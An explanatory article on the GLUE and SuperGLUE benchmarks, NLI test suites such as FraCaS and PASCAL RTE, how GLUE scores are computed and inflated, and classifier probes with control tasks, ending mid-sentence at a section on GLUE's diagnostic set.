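# GLUE and the difference between applied-task benchmarks and tests of specific semantic phenomena

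## What are the two ways of testing language understanding, and where did they come from?

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) tests how well computer systems handle written English. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it from nine tasks that other researchers had already published, such as judging whether a film review is favourable or whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a given question. Systems are ranked publicly by their average score across the tasks. GLUE also includes a much smaller set of 1,100 examples, which don't count towards the average. Experts prepared each of these to test a particular feature of language, such as double negation.

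The two parts of that release belong to two older traditions. An applied-task benchmark, like GLUE's nine tasks, collects examples of work that people want done and measures how much of it a system gets right. A phenomenon test suite starts from a list of things a competent reader can do, such as seeing what a "not" applies to or telling whether an event really took place, and tests each one with its own examples. In 2018 some of the people who build such tests suggested that the two kinds of results might agree only partly, although one would expect a system that cannot follow a negation to misread reviews and news reports as well.

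### Benchmarks, models and inference

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers and a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare systems on equal terms. Its makers normally divide the examples into a training set, a development set and a test set. Developers train a system on the first, check their progress on the second, and use the third only at the end, because a system trained on the test questions could answer them from memory. GLUE's organizers keep the test answers private for four of its datasets, and entrants upload their predictions to a website that scores them.

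Most systems now evaluated with these tests are language models, programs that learn the statistical patterns of text. They are commonly trained in two stages. Pretraining exposes the model to a large amount of general text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model with labelled examples of one task. GLUE's film-review task, for example, provides about 67,000 sentences, each marked positive or negative. A high score after fine-tuning reflects both what the model learned in pretraining and what it learned from the labelled examples.

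Both traditions use natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a system must decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Many authors call the task by an older name, recognizing textual entailment (RTE). *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) gives an example from a large dataset based on photograph captions. The premise is "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog". The hypothesis "A woman is on the phone" follows from it and is labeled entailment, while "A woman is sleeping" contradicts it. "A woman is walking her dog" is labeled neutral, meaning that the caption does not settle the matter. A strict reader might object that someone who is standing is not walking, which suggests that the task uses the idea of inference loosely. The format is popular anyway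 because one can restate almost any claim about a sentence's meaning as a claim about what follows from it.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. NLI datasets can fall short on this. Poliak, Haldar and colleagues (2018), in *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation*, cite earlier work on models that are given only the hypothesis, not the premise. On at least six datasets, such a model did significantly better than always guessing the most common label. It could not infer anything from a premise it was not given, so it relied on surface cues, which are features of the wording that happen to occur with one label.

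### Test suites and test corpora

Researchers were discussing how to test language systems before any of these datasets existed. Poliak recounts that a 1988 workshop covered both how to measure "black-box" performance and which linguistic theories should guide the writing of test suites. In 1995, Stephan Oepen and Klaus Netter gave the distinction between test corpora and test suites its lasting form. They used "test corpora" for collections of naturally occurring text and "test suite" for a "systematic collection of linguistic expressions", often with notes describing each item.

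They credited test suites with five advantages. The author controls the data, and can keep the vocabulary constant while changing only the construction under test. Coverage is systematic, items do not repeat one another, and the annotation is coherent. A suite can also include negative data, such as ungrammatical sentences, which ordinary text seldom supplies. Coverage is probably the most important advantage for what follows. Suppose a construction occurs in one sentence out of 200, and a test corpus has 1,000 sentences. A system that gets every instance wrong loses half a percentage point, too little to notice on a ranking. A suite with fifty items on that construction would make the failure obvious.

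A corpus has the advantage of containing constructions in roughly the same proportions as real text. Failing at a rare construction may matter very little to users, but a test suite doesn't show which constructions are rare. Oepen and Netter wanted both kinds of test, with the suites building on corpora wherever possible. They were unhappy with the suites of their day, most of which were made for one system or simply listed examples that somebody had found interesting.

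Poliak also distinguishes between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation. An intrinsic evaluation of a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, checks whether its analyses are correct. An extrinsic evaluation puts the parser inside a larger system, such as one that extracts answers from documents, and checks whether the answers improve. Proper extrinsic evaluation is often infeasible in a university laboratory, so researchers use intrinsic tests instead. Poliak describes finding intrinsic tests that correlate with extrinsic ones as an open problem. For example, he warns that many of the usual intrinsic tests of word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent single words inside many systems, might not correlate with usefulness in larger tasks, although some later studies did find a correlation. He counts GLUE as extrinsic, although it repackages existing test corpora and does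 not test systems in a working product with users.

Phenomenon test suites share much of their vocabulary with a related method, the classifier probe, and in the literature of 2018 "probing" can mean either. A classifier probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal representations to see whether it can recover some property, such as word order, from them. It can give different results from a test suite, which evaluates the model's answers, because a model may hold information that it never uses in answering.

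### FraCaS

The best-known early test suite for meaning is FraCaS, which Robin Cooper and many other linguists wrote by hand between December 1993 and January 1996 with European research funding. Each problem has one or more premises, a question, and an answer of yes, no or don't know. The first problem has the premise "An Italian became the world's greatest tenor" and the question "Was there an Italian who became the world's greatest tenor?", and the answer is yes. Bill MacCartney later rewrote the questions as statements, which put the suite in the format now used for NLI.

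The problems fall into nine classes: generalized quantifiers (words like "most" and "few"), plurals, anaphora (pronouns and other expressions that refer back), ellipsis, adjectives, comparatives, temporal reference, verbs, and attitudes such as belief. Cooper and his colleagues meant the suite to evaluate semantic theories as well as computer systems, which helps explain why the sentences are so simple. A theory of quantifiers has to give the right answer in simple cases, and the other complexities of a newspaper sentence would make that harder to test.

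FraCaS has about 350 problems, far too few to train a neural network on. It is also small for measuring performance, with fewer than forty problems per class on average, so one answer can change a class score by more than two percentage points.

### The PASCAL challenges

The applied tradition came to inference differently. In 2005 PASCAL, a European research network, held the Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge. The organizers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, explained their reasoning in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). Question answering, information extraction, summarization and the evaluation of machine translation all need to detect when one wording conveys what another does. But each field tested its methods by their effect on its own application, which made the methods hard to compare, and inference could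 serve as a common task. For example, a program that answers the question "What does Peugeot manufacture?" has to recognize that "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" supports the statement "Peugeot manufactures cars".

Annotators collected pairs from seven settings: search, comparable news stories, reading comprehension, question answering, information extraction, machine translation and paraphrase. For question answering, they paired a passage returned by a working system with a statement made from the question and its proposed answer. The dataset had 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing, half of them true and half false.

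The systems did badly, with overall accuracies between 50 and 60 percent when guessing would give 50. A simple program that only measured word overlap reached 56.8 percent, and most of the submitted systems did no better, including some that used logical provers. A group from Microsoft Research analysed the test pairs by hand instead of entering a system. They estimated that perfect use of syntax alone would settle 37 percent of the pairs, and syntax with a thesaurus 49 percent. A single accuracy figure did not separate these kinds of pairs, so a team that scored 55 percent could not tell from it what its system lacked.

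The PASCAL organizers wrote that results on their dataset "do not predict directly the performance figures within a particular application". They had favoured non-trivial pairs and used equal numbers of true and false ones, so the mixture did not match any real stream of text. Later rounds moved closer to practical applications. The contest joined the Text Analysis Conference in 2008, and *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* describes a pilot task in the fifth round as the first to look for entailments in a real text corpus, within a summarization setting.

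### What should count as an inference?

In formal semantics, sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every possible circumstance in which A is true. The PASCAL organizers used a much looser definition, under which a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, given common knowledge. Very probable inferences count. One of their texts mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organizers conceded that, in theory, he could have been severely wounded in 1993 and died some months later, but they marked the pair true. The guidelines for the next round, which Poliak's survey reprints, include a pair that depends on knowing that a country's president is also a citizen of that country.

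In 2005, Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected that the examples mix true entailments with several other things. Some rest on conventional implicature, a suggestion that a word carries by convention, as "but" suggests a contrast. Others rest on conversational implicature, which a reader infers by assuming that the writer is being cooperative. For example, "some of the students passed" suggests that not all did. Still others depend on facts about the world. Zaenen and her co-authors wanted the task defined in linguistic terms, and did not hold systems "responsible for knowledge of what goes on in the world". They did think that a system had to handle textual inference before anyone could credit it with understanding. In practice, when a system fails the pair about the president, its developers cannot tell whether it misinterpreted the sentence or lacked a fact about presidents.

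Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that standard theories of linguistic semantics are sometimes unsuited to the task. *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) reports that his criterion was what a human "would be happy to infer" from a text, and calls this probably the loosest definition available. In his talk *Robust Textual Inference* (2006), Manning likewise asks for the conclusions a human would draw, using any common-sense knowledge they need. He had applications in mind. Someone who searches for effects of cell phones on male fertility wants the article reporting that mobile phones may reduce sperm counts, even though connecting the two takes knowledge of biology rather than grammar.

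Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied in a manuscript called *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding*. As the title suggests, they held that one can draw boundaries between kinds of inference without excluding any. They also cared about applications. Karttunen (2007), for example, ended a retrospective on his own research by applying his earlier work in semantics to textual inference and question answering.

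The challenge data provide mixed evidence for Manning's criterion. If people simply recognize a good inference when they meet one, they should agree with each other. After the first round, teams who judged portions of the data matched the official answers on 91 to 96 percent of pairs, but those pairs had already been filtered for agreement. The original annotators had agreed on only about 80 percent. The organizers dropped the rest, and one of them then removed a further 13 percent or so that looked controversial, so around a third of the pairs never reached the dataset. Human judgment therefore gives a usable standard for the clear cases and a weaker one for the others. Later work that Poliak discusses treats much of the disagreement as legitimate and proposes that systems predict the spread of human answers instead of a single label.

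The dispute is easier to settle if we know what the test is for. A buyer who wants to know whether a system draws useful conclusions has good reason to prefer Manning's criterion, while a developer looking for the cause of a failure needs the boundaries that Zaenen and her co-authors wanted.

### The statements of 2018

Some researchers tried to combine the two approaches. Yuret (2007), in *Targeted Textual Entailments*, proposed inference questions that each test one competence. From "I saw the bird using a telescope", a system should accept "I used a telescope" and reject "The bird used a telescope", which tests its parsing without asking it for a parse. Bentivogli, Cabrio, Dagan, Magnini and colleagues (2010), in *Building Textual Entailment Specialized Data Sets*, described a way of making pairs that isolate a single phenomenon. One limit of breaking inferences up like this is that a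 system still has to work out how the negation or the passive affects the meaning of the particular sentence. Zaenen, Condoravdi and de Paiva (2014), introducing a journal issue on the subject, report a study that split RTE pairs into small steps and found that the presence of most phenomena did not predict whether the answer was yes or no.

Meanwhile, researchers used two new NLI datasets mainly to compete for the top score. SNLI (2015) has about 570,000 pairs and MultiNLI (2017) about 433,000, enough to train neural networks. Crowd workers could write any hypothesis they liked, so researchers could not tell from a high accuracy which kinds of reasoning a model had mastered. To fill this gap, Poliak and colleagues built the Diverse NLI Collection by converting existing annotations of seven phenomena, including puns and whether an event happened, into more than half a million pairs.

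They wrote that GLUE is concerned with applied tasks, while their own collection is concerned with "explicitly distinguished aspects of meaning". One might conjecture, they said, that researchers must "solve" the aspects of meaning in order eventually to "solve" the applied tasks, but "it may be that these goals only partially overlap". They made this remark in a section on related work and offered no measurements to support it. The distinction between the two projects was also not sharp, since their collection includes sentiment analysis and relation extraction, which are applied tasks, and GLUE includes a test of grammatical acceptability with sentences from linguistics publications.

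Wang and colleagues did not expect scores on GLUE's diagnostic set, their name for the 1,100 expert examples, to reflect overall performance or performance in applications. They had picked the examples by hand, and NLI has "no natural input distribution", meaning that there is no everyday stream of premise and hypothesis pairs for a test to sample. They offered the set for analysing errors and comparing models, and advised against comparing one category of phenomenon with another. Yet in the same paper they describe the set as covering challenges "that we expect models must handle to robustly solve the tasks".

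The two remarks are compatible, and seeing why helps to pull apart three claims that the word "overlap" runs together.

One claim is that handling the phenomena is necessary for the applied tasks. A single model that does very well on the tasks but fails on negation or quantifiers would count against it. However, the words "robustly" and "solve" leave room for a defense. If the model got its high score through surface cues, a defender can reply that it beat the dataset without solving the task, and the dispute is then about the benchmark's construct validity. Poliak and colleagues make a related claim that is easier to defend. They argue that poor results on their collection should rule out human-level understanding, though good results would not prove it. Their claim is about understanding, so we can't directly infer from it whether a system can sort film reviews.

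Another claim is that handling these phenomena is enough to do well on applied tasks. Few people have said this outright, and the PASCAL pairs make it look doubtful because so many of them require facts about presidents or factories. The claim would be false if a model passed every item on quantifiers but failed at question answering because it lacked such facts.

The remaining claim is a statistical one, that the two kinds of test rank models in the same order. This can be true even if models can do well on applied tasks without handling the specific phenomena. For example, three models might score 70, 80 and 90 on applied tasks, and 35, 37 and 39 on a suite where guessing gives 33. The rankings match, though none of the models can handle the phenomena. The claim can also be false when doing well on the tasks does require handling the phenomena. Models that score 95, 96 and 97 on the tasks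 might score 92, 91 and 90 on the suite, which reverses the order even though all three are competent. Someone choosing between models cares mostly about this claim, while someone who wants to know what a model understands cares more about the other two.

In 2020 there was still little direct evidence on any of them. Poliak observed that researchers had used the new phenomenon datasets almost entirely to test models built for NLI, and that only a few studies had used them to test systems trained for applied tasks such as translation.

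## What does a GLUE score tell you?

A GLUE score is the unweighted average of a system's results on nine tasks, out of a maximum of 100. Researchers have used it more than any other number as a sign of success on applied tasks, so a comparison with test suites for specific semantic phenomena depends on what goes into the score. The tasks differ a lot in size and in how they are scored, and on some of them a system can do quite well by guessing.

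### The nine tasks

Wang and colleagues preferred existing datasets because researchers had implicitly agreed that these were challenging and interesting, but they left out some well-known ones that systems had nearly solved.

Two of the tasks use single sentences. The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) takes sentences from books and articles on linguistic theory, and the system predicts whether each one is grammatical English. *Concrete Subspace Learning based Interference Elimination for Multi-task Model Fusion* (2023) reproduces an acceptable one, "Our friends won't buy this analysis, let alone the next one we propose." In SST-2, the film-review task, "two dull, joyless hours" (an invented example) would count as negative.

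Three tasks are about similarity. In MRPC and QQP, the system predicts whether two sentences mean the same thing. MRPC uses pairs of sentences from news reports, and QQP uses pairs of questions from the website Quora. For example, "How do I learn to swim?" and "What is the best way to learn swimming?" would plausibly count as a match in QQP. In STS-B, the system predicts how people rated the similarity of two sentences on a scale from 1 to 5.

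The other four are inference tasks. MNLI is the MultiNLI dataset. Some of its test pairs come from the same genres as the training data ("matched") and the rest come from other genres ("mismatched"). RTE merges data from four rounds of the challenge that PASCAL began. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) gives an RTE item whose text reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident". He did have one, but the text doesn't mention it, so the correct answer is that the hypothesis does not follow. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia, and the system predicts whether the sentence contains the answer.

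WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with pronouns that simple statistics cannot resolve. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". The hypothesis replaces the pronoun with one of its possible referents, and the system predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the sentence. In this example, "The demonstrators feared violence" does not follow.

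The last column of the table shows the best system that Wang and colleagues tested in 2018.

| Task | What the system predicts | Training examples | Measure | Best 2018 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation | 33.6 |
| SST-2 | Is the review positive? | 67,000 | accuracy | 90.4 |
| MRPC | Do the news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | accuracy / F1 | 78.0 / 84.4 |
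| QQP | Do the questions mean the same? | 364,000 | accuracy / F1 | 84.3 / 63.1 |
| STS-B | How similar are the sentences? | 7,000 | Pearson / Spearman correlation | 74.2 / 72.3 |
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither? | 393,000 | accuracy, matched / mismatched | 74.1 / 74.5 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | accuracy | 79.8 |
| RTE | Does the hypothesis follow? | 2,500 | accuracy | 58.9 |
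| WNLI | Does the sentence follow with the pronoun replaced? | 634 | accuracy | 65.1 |

Wang and colleagues included the small training sets on purpose. A system that learns each task separately has little data to learn from in RTE's 2,500 pairs, so they expected such tasks to favor systems that carry knowledge over from pretraining or from other tasks. The RTE results fit that expectation. Guessing gives about 50 percent, and their best system got 58.9 in 2018. By mid-2019 the best result was 86.3. MNLI's much larger training set helped. *RoBERTa* (2019) fine-tuned its pretrained model on MNLI first and then on RTE. A high RTE score may therefore come in large part from training on another inference dataset. GLUE's designers wanted to encourage that kind of transfer, but it makes the score weaker evidence of what a model learned from ordinary text.

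### From nine results to one number

The best 2018 baseline was a recurrent neural network that learned all the tasks together. It used word representations from ELMo, a pretrained language model, and an attention mechanism that matched words across the two sentences of a pair. When a task has two measures, GLUE's scoring rule averages them first, which gives 81.2 for MRPC, 73.7 for QQP, 73.25 for STS-B and 74.3 for MNLI. The overall score is then

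(33.6 + 90.4 + 81.2 + 73.7 + 73.25 + 74.3 + 79.8 + 58.9 + 65.1) / 9 = 630.25 / 9 ≈ 70.0

These nine numbers are not in the same units. The 33.6 for CoLA is a Matthews correlation coefficient multiplied by 100. If TP and TN are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the system labels correctly, FP is the number of unacceptable sentences it accepts, and FN is the number of acceptable ones it rejects, the coefficient is

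MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

CoLA is scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. Wang and colleagues followed CoLA's creators in using it because the labels are unbalanced. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) reports that about 70 percent of the sentences are acceptable, so a program that accepted every sentence would reach 70 percent accuracy without learning any grammar.

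Suppose a system is tested on 700 acceptable and 300 unacceptable sentences. It accepts 630 of the first group and rejects 120 of the second. Its accuracy is 75 percent, but its Matthews correlation coefficient is (630 × 120 − 180 × 70) / √(810 × 700 × 300 × 190), or about 0.35. The same answers would therefore score 75 on one measure and 35 on the other, a difference that would shift the GLUE average by more than four points.

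MRPC has the opposite problem, because a program can score high on it without looking at the sentences. About 68 percent of its pairs are paraphrases. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true paraphrases it finds). A program that always answered "yes" would get an accuracy of about 68 and an F1 of about 81, for a task score near 74.5. The 2018 baseline's 81.2 on MRPC is only about seven points higher, though it looks far better than the same baseline's 33.6 on CoLA.

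On WNLI, none of the 2018 systems beat the 65.1 percent scored by always answering "not entailed," so Wang and colleagues entered 65.1 for all of them. That score accounts for 7.2 of the best baseline's 70.0 points.

Systems with the same average can also have quite different abilities. In the 2018 results, a plain recurrent network trained on each task separately scored 63.9, and so did InferSent, a model that turns each sentence into a single vector. The recurrent network led by 15.7 to 4.5 on CoLA, while InferSent led by about 11 points on STS-B. Someone building a tool to find similar sentences would have good reason to choose InferSent, but couldn't tell that from the average. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues say they counted each task equally because they lacked a fair criterion for weighting them.

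### Faults in WNLI and QNLI

WNLI's training set has equal numbers of the two labels, but 65 percent of its test pairs are "not entailed". In the development set, premises from the training set often reappear with a different hypothesis and the opposite label. Suppose the training set pairs the sentence about the councilmen with the hypothesis that the councilmen feared violence, labeled "entailed". The development set then pairs the same sentence with a hypothesis about the demonstrators, labeled "not entailed". A system that has memorized the sentence with its first label will answer "entailed" again and be wrong. A neural network can easily memorize the 634 training pairs. Two of the 2018 baselines got only 9.9 percent of the development pairs right, while random guessing would get about half.

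Developers responded by avoiding WNLI. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the pretrained model that most later GLUE entries built on, mentions problems with the task's construction and says that BERT's entry always predicted the majority class. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, disputed the idea that the task must be broken. People got 95.9 percent of the test pairs right, one of the highest human results on any of the nine tasks. The test questions have clear answers, but the training and development sets give a system very little help in learning them.

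The first release of QNLI had an artifact that let systems solve an easier task than intended. Wang and colleagues released a corrected version but don't say what the artifact was. Leaderboard entrants still found a way to make the task easier. Systems are supposed to judge each pair of question and sentence separately. Several teams instead compared all the candidate sentences for a question and marked only the best one as the answer. This helps because a system can pick the most likely sentence without being able to tell whether any one sentence, taken alone, contains the answer.

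*RoBERTa* says that this method "significantly simplifies the task". RoBERTa scored 94.7 on the development set with the ordinary method and 98.9 on the test set with the ranking method (leaderboard of July 25, 2019). The 98.9 came from an ensemble, a group of models that vote, so the method doesn't account for the whole difference. But a four-point gain on one task raises the average by almost half a point, and RoBERTa led the next system that day by 0.1. *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) describes an entry that treated QNLI's first release as a ranking task and its second as a classification task, then merged the results.

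### The human baseline

GLUE had no human score at first. Nangia and Bowman estimated one by hiring crowdworkers, who read short instructions for a task and practiced on 20 examples. Five workers then labeled each of up to 500 test items, and the majority vote counted as the human answer. The average human score was 87.1. As of May 24, 2019, the best system scored 83.9, up from 70.0 when GLUE launched the year before.

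WNLI accounts for that gap. The best system, an early version of MT-DNN, scored 65.1 on WNLI, the same as always guessing the most common answer, while crowdworkers scored 95.9. On the other eight tasks, the system averaged 86.2 and the crowdworkers averaged 85.9, although their QNLI scores come from different releases of the dataset.

A few weeks later an MT-DNN ensemble reached 87.6 and passed the human average. Synced's *Microsoft MT-DNN Surpasses Human Baselines on GLUE Benchmark Score* (2019) reported the result on June 18 and noted a huge improvement on WNLI, from 65.1 to 89 percent. That jump added 2.7 points to the average, and without it the ensemble would have scored about 84.9. The SuperGLUE paper attributes the sudden progress on WNLI to a heuristic for producing extra training data. Undoing GLUE's conversion also helped. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* notes that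 the items are much easier when turned back into questions about what a pronoun refers to. RoBERTa's developers did this and trained their model to score the right noun phrase above the others in the sentence. The ensemble passed the human average largely because of a better way of setting up 146 pronoun questions, although headlines presented the result as machines overtaking people on language understanding.

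The human baseline of 87.1 is also an odd standard. On QQP, the crowdworkers got an F1 of 59.5, while the early MT-DNN got 72.7. Nangia and Bowman could not work out from the data what rule the original labels followed, so they could not explain it to the workers, but the model had 364,000 labeled pairs to learn it from. When they kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, the human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, which widened the human lead over BERT from 6.6 points to 10.2. On CoLA, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while five linguistics PhD students had earlier scored 71.3. A model that scores above 87.1 is better than briefly trained crowdworkers at matching the labels, some of which are hard to justify.

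People were better at learning from few examples. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on at most 500 examples per task, its average score fell from 80.5 to 68.5, below the best baseline of 2018. The leaderboard didn't measure this, since entrants could use all the training data.

Scores kept rising after that, but slowly. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023) report in *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* that the top system scored 88.5 on July 25, 2019, and 91.3 on January 1, 2022. The 2022 leader was their own model, Vega v1, and the runner-up scored 91.2. On WNLI, Vega v1 scored 97.9 and the runner-up 95.9, a difference of three test items out of 146. Those three answers added more than 0.2 to Vega v1's average, so without them it would have lost first place. For WNLI, Zhong and colleagues had used "transductive" fine-tuning, in which the model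 labels the test items itself, trains on them with those labels, and repeats. The model never trains on the true answers, but it does adapt to the particular questions in the test.

### SuperGLUE

The best GLUE score in early July 2019 was 88.4. The organizers decided that this left too little room for improvement and wrote that GLUE was "no longer a suitable metric" for progress, although some of its tasks and several phenomena in the diagnostic set remained difficult.

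GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, has eight tasks. The organizers received about 30 proposals and looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and a BERT-based system could not. They kept RTE and the Winograd sentences, but turned the Winograd sentences into questions about pronouns and made sure that the training and test sets shared none of them. The new tasks include yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, and a test of causal reasoning called COPA. In one COPA item, the system is given "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and has to choose whether the cause was the sun rising or someone cutting the grass. Seven of the eight tasks have fewer than 10,000 training examples.

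SuperGLUE also changed the rules. Entrants may not use the unlabeled test items to develop a system, which rules out Vega v1's method for WNLI. They also may not share information between test items, which rules out the ranking method for QNLI. GLUE allowed two submissions a day, to stop people from tuning their systems to the hidden answers by trial and error, and SuperGLUE added a limit of six a month.

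In the 2019 SuperGLUE paper, the organizers' best BERT-based system scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8. The organizers thought the gaps would be hard to close, but about twenty months later Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score. On the leaderboard of January 6, 2021, it had 89.9 as a single model and 90.3 as an ensemble. Microsoft also reported a GLUE score of 90.8, but said the model was "by no means" at the human level, because people can solve a new task with little or no demonstration.

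Whether DeBERTa had passed people depends partly on how the scores are averaged. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated the SuperGLUE ranking with geometric and harmonic means, which penalize a low score on one task more heavily than an ordinary average does, and people moved from third place to first. However, its human scores of 88.73 and 87.96 can be reproduced only by including the two diagnostic sets, which the official average omits. One of these is GLUE's set of expert examples, where people were well ahead of the models in the 2019 results. Including a test of specific phenomena may therefore have contributed as much to the reversal as changing the type of mean.

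The benchmarks' names encouraged people to read more into these scores. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that presenting GLUE and SuperGLUE as "general" suggests that success on their particular tasks is progress toward a full solution to language understanding. *On General Language Understanding* (2023) says that when a model outscores people, either machines have acquired general language understanding or the benchmarks failed to capture its breadth, and it reports that the consensus favored the second explanation. That seems right for the systems of 2021, given how much the WNLI and QNLI results depended on how the tasks were set up.

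### Do other tasks produce another winner?

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested how much a ranking of models depends on the choice of tasks. They ranked about 55 models by their average scores on different combinations of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. Across the 70 possible combinations of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and there were nearly 60 different top-three rankings.

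Most of the models were variants of the Transformer, so many of them presumably had similar scores. The result is a good reason to distrust rankings of models with similar scores, but it doesn't suggest that a different choice of tasks would put the 2018 baseline above DeBERTa.

Changing how task scores are combined, while keeping the same tasks, seems to matter less. *What are the best systems?* (2022) compared rankings by average score with rankings that combine each system's position on the separate tasks. On three benchmarks, including GLUE, the correlation between the two rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, was between 0.80 and 1. A tau of 0.80 means that nine out of ten pairs of systems keep the same order.

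Dehghani and colleagues also worried about the kind of model that a popular benchmark encourages. Seven of GLUE's tasks present two pieces of text and ask how they relate. These tasks suit models that compare the two texts word by word, as Transformers do, but such comparison is often too slow for a real system that has to search millions of documents. They suggest that researchers might have put more work into different designs if GLUE had used other, equally reasonable tasks. GLUE became close to compulsory. Among papers on improving pretrained language models, Dehghani and colleagues found that all those with more than 500 citations used it.

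### GLUE in 2025

Researchers still use GLUE for smaller questions. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) uses it to test a change in how BERT combines its internal representations before it classifies a text. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) uses it to compare optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training, on RoBERTa. Both papers compare ways of building or training the same model, so the human baseline is irrelevant. The tasks take little compute to run, and there are years of earlier results to compare with. But papers differ in which tasks they include in "the GLUE average". *MaxPoolBERT* lists WNLI among its nine tasks, while *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* describes leaving it out as standard practice. Leaving it out would raise the 2018 baseline's score from 70.0 to 70.6, a larger difference than the one between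 first and second place in January 2022.

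## How do tests of specific semantic phenomena work?

A GLUE average doesn't show which kinds of sentence a model gets wrong. To find out, researchers can score the model's answers to controlled examples, as in a phenomenon test suite, or train a classifier, called a probe, on its internal representations.

### Classifier probes and control tasks

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method in general terms. Developers train a model f to turn a text x into an output y. Layer l of the model produces a list of numbers, the representation f_l(x). Without changing f, a researcher then trains a probe g to predict a property z from f_l(x). In Belinkov's example, f classifies sentiment and g predicts each word's part of speech. If g does well on new text, f_l(x) presumably carries information about parts of speech.

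Probing can help explain a failure that a test suite only detects. Suppose a model wrongly answers that a cancelled meeting took place. If a probe can distinguish cancelled events from ones that took place, the model contains the information but fails to use it. If the probe can't, the model may lack the information or may store it in a form the probe can't read.

A successful probe can be hard to interpret because it learns from labelled examples too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether high accuracy shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. If the representation preserves the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. For example, a part-of-speech probe could identify each word from its representation and memorize that "the" is a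 determiner.

Their reply was the control task. For part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags, they took every distinct word in the vocabulary and drew a tag for it at random. If "dog" drew "verb", every "dog" in the data became a verb, whatever the sentence. There is no grammar to find in such labels, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

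They tried this on the first layer of ELMo. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the layer's numbers, reached 97.2 percent accuracy on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's extra tenth of a point on real tags is poor evidence about ELMo, since the network could learn almost any labelling. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, the usual method of restraining probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

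Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 vs. 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences, where much of semantics lies. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its result on real ones. By selectivity it would be the worst probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. This objection seems fair, because a representation that identifies each word clearly makes random labels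 easier to memorize. As an alternative, Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) estimates how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations, a measure that reflects both the probe's complexity and its accuracy.

Controls of this kind do not show that the model uses what the probe finds. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so knowing the value could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property. A probe result is therefore evidence about what a representation contains. Finding out what the model does with that information requires intervening in the representation or examining the model's answers.

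Researchers still use control tasks on current models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, presents them as the baseline for probe performance. Other researchers have adapted them to new confounders. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns control labels by position in a chain of reasoning, because its probes could have exploited position. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes stayed at about 50 percent on a task with two possible answers, while the real probes got at least 99.97 percent, so there is little reason to think the real probes learned the task by themselves.

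### The making of GLUE's diagnostic set

GLUE's diagnostic set judges answers. Wang and colleagues began with a list of phenomena based roughly on FraCaS and sorted them into four broad categories:

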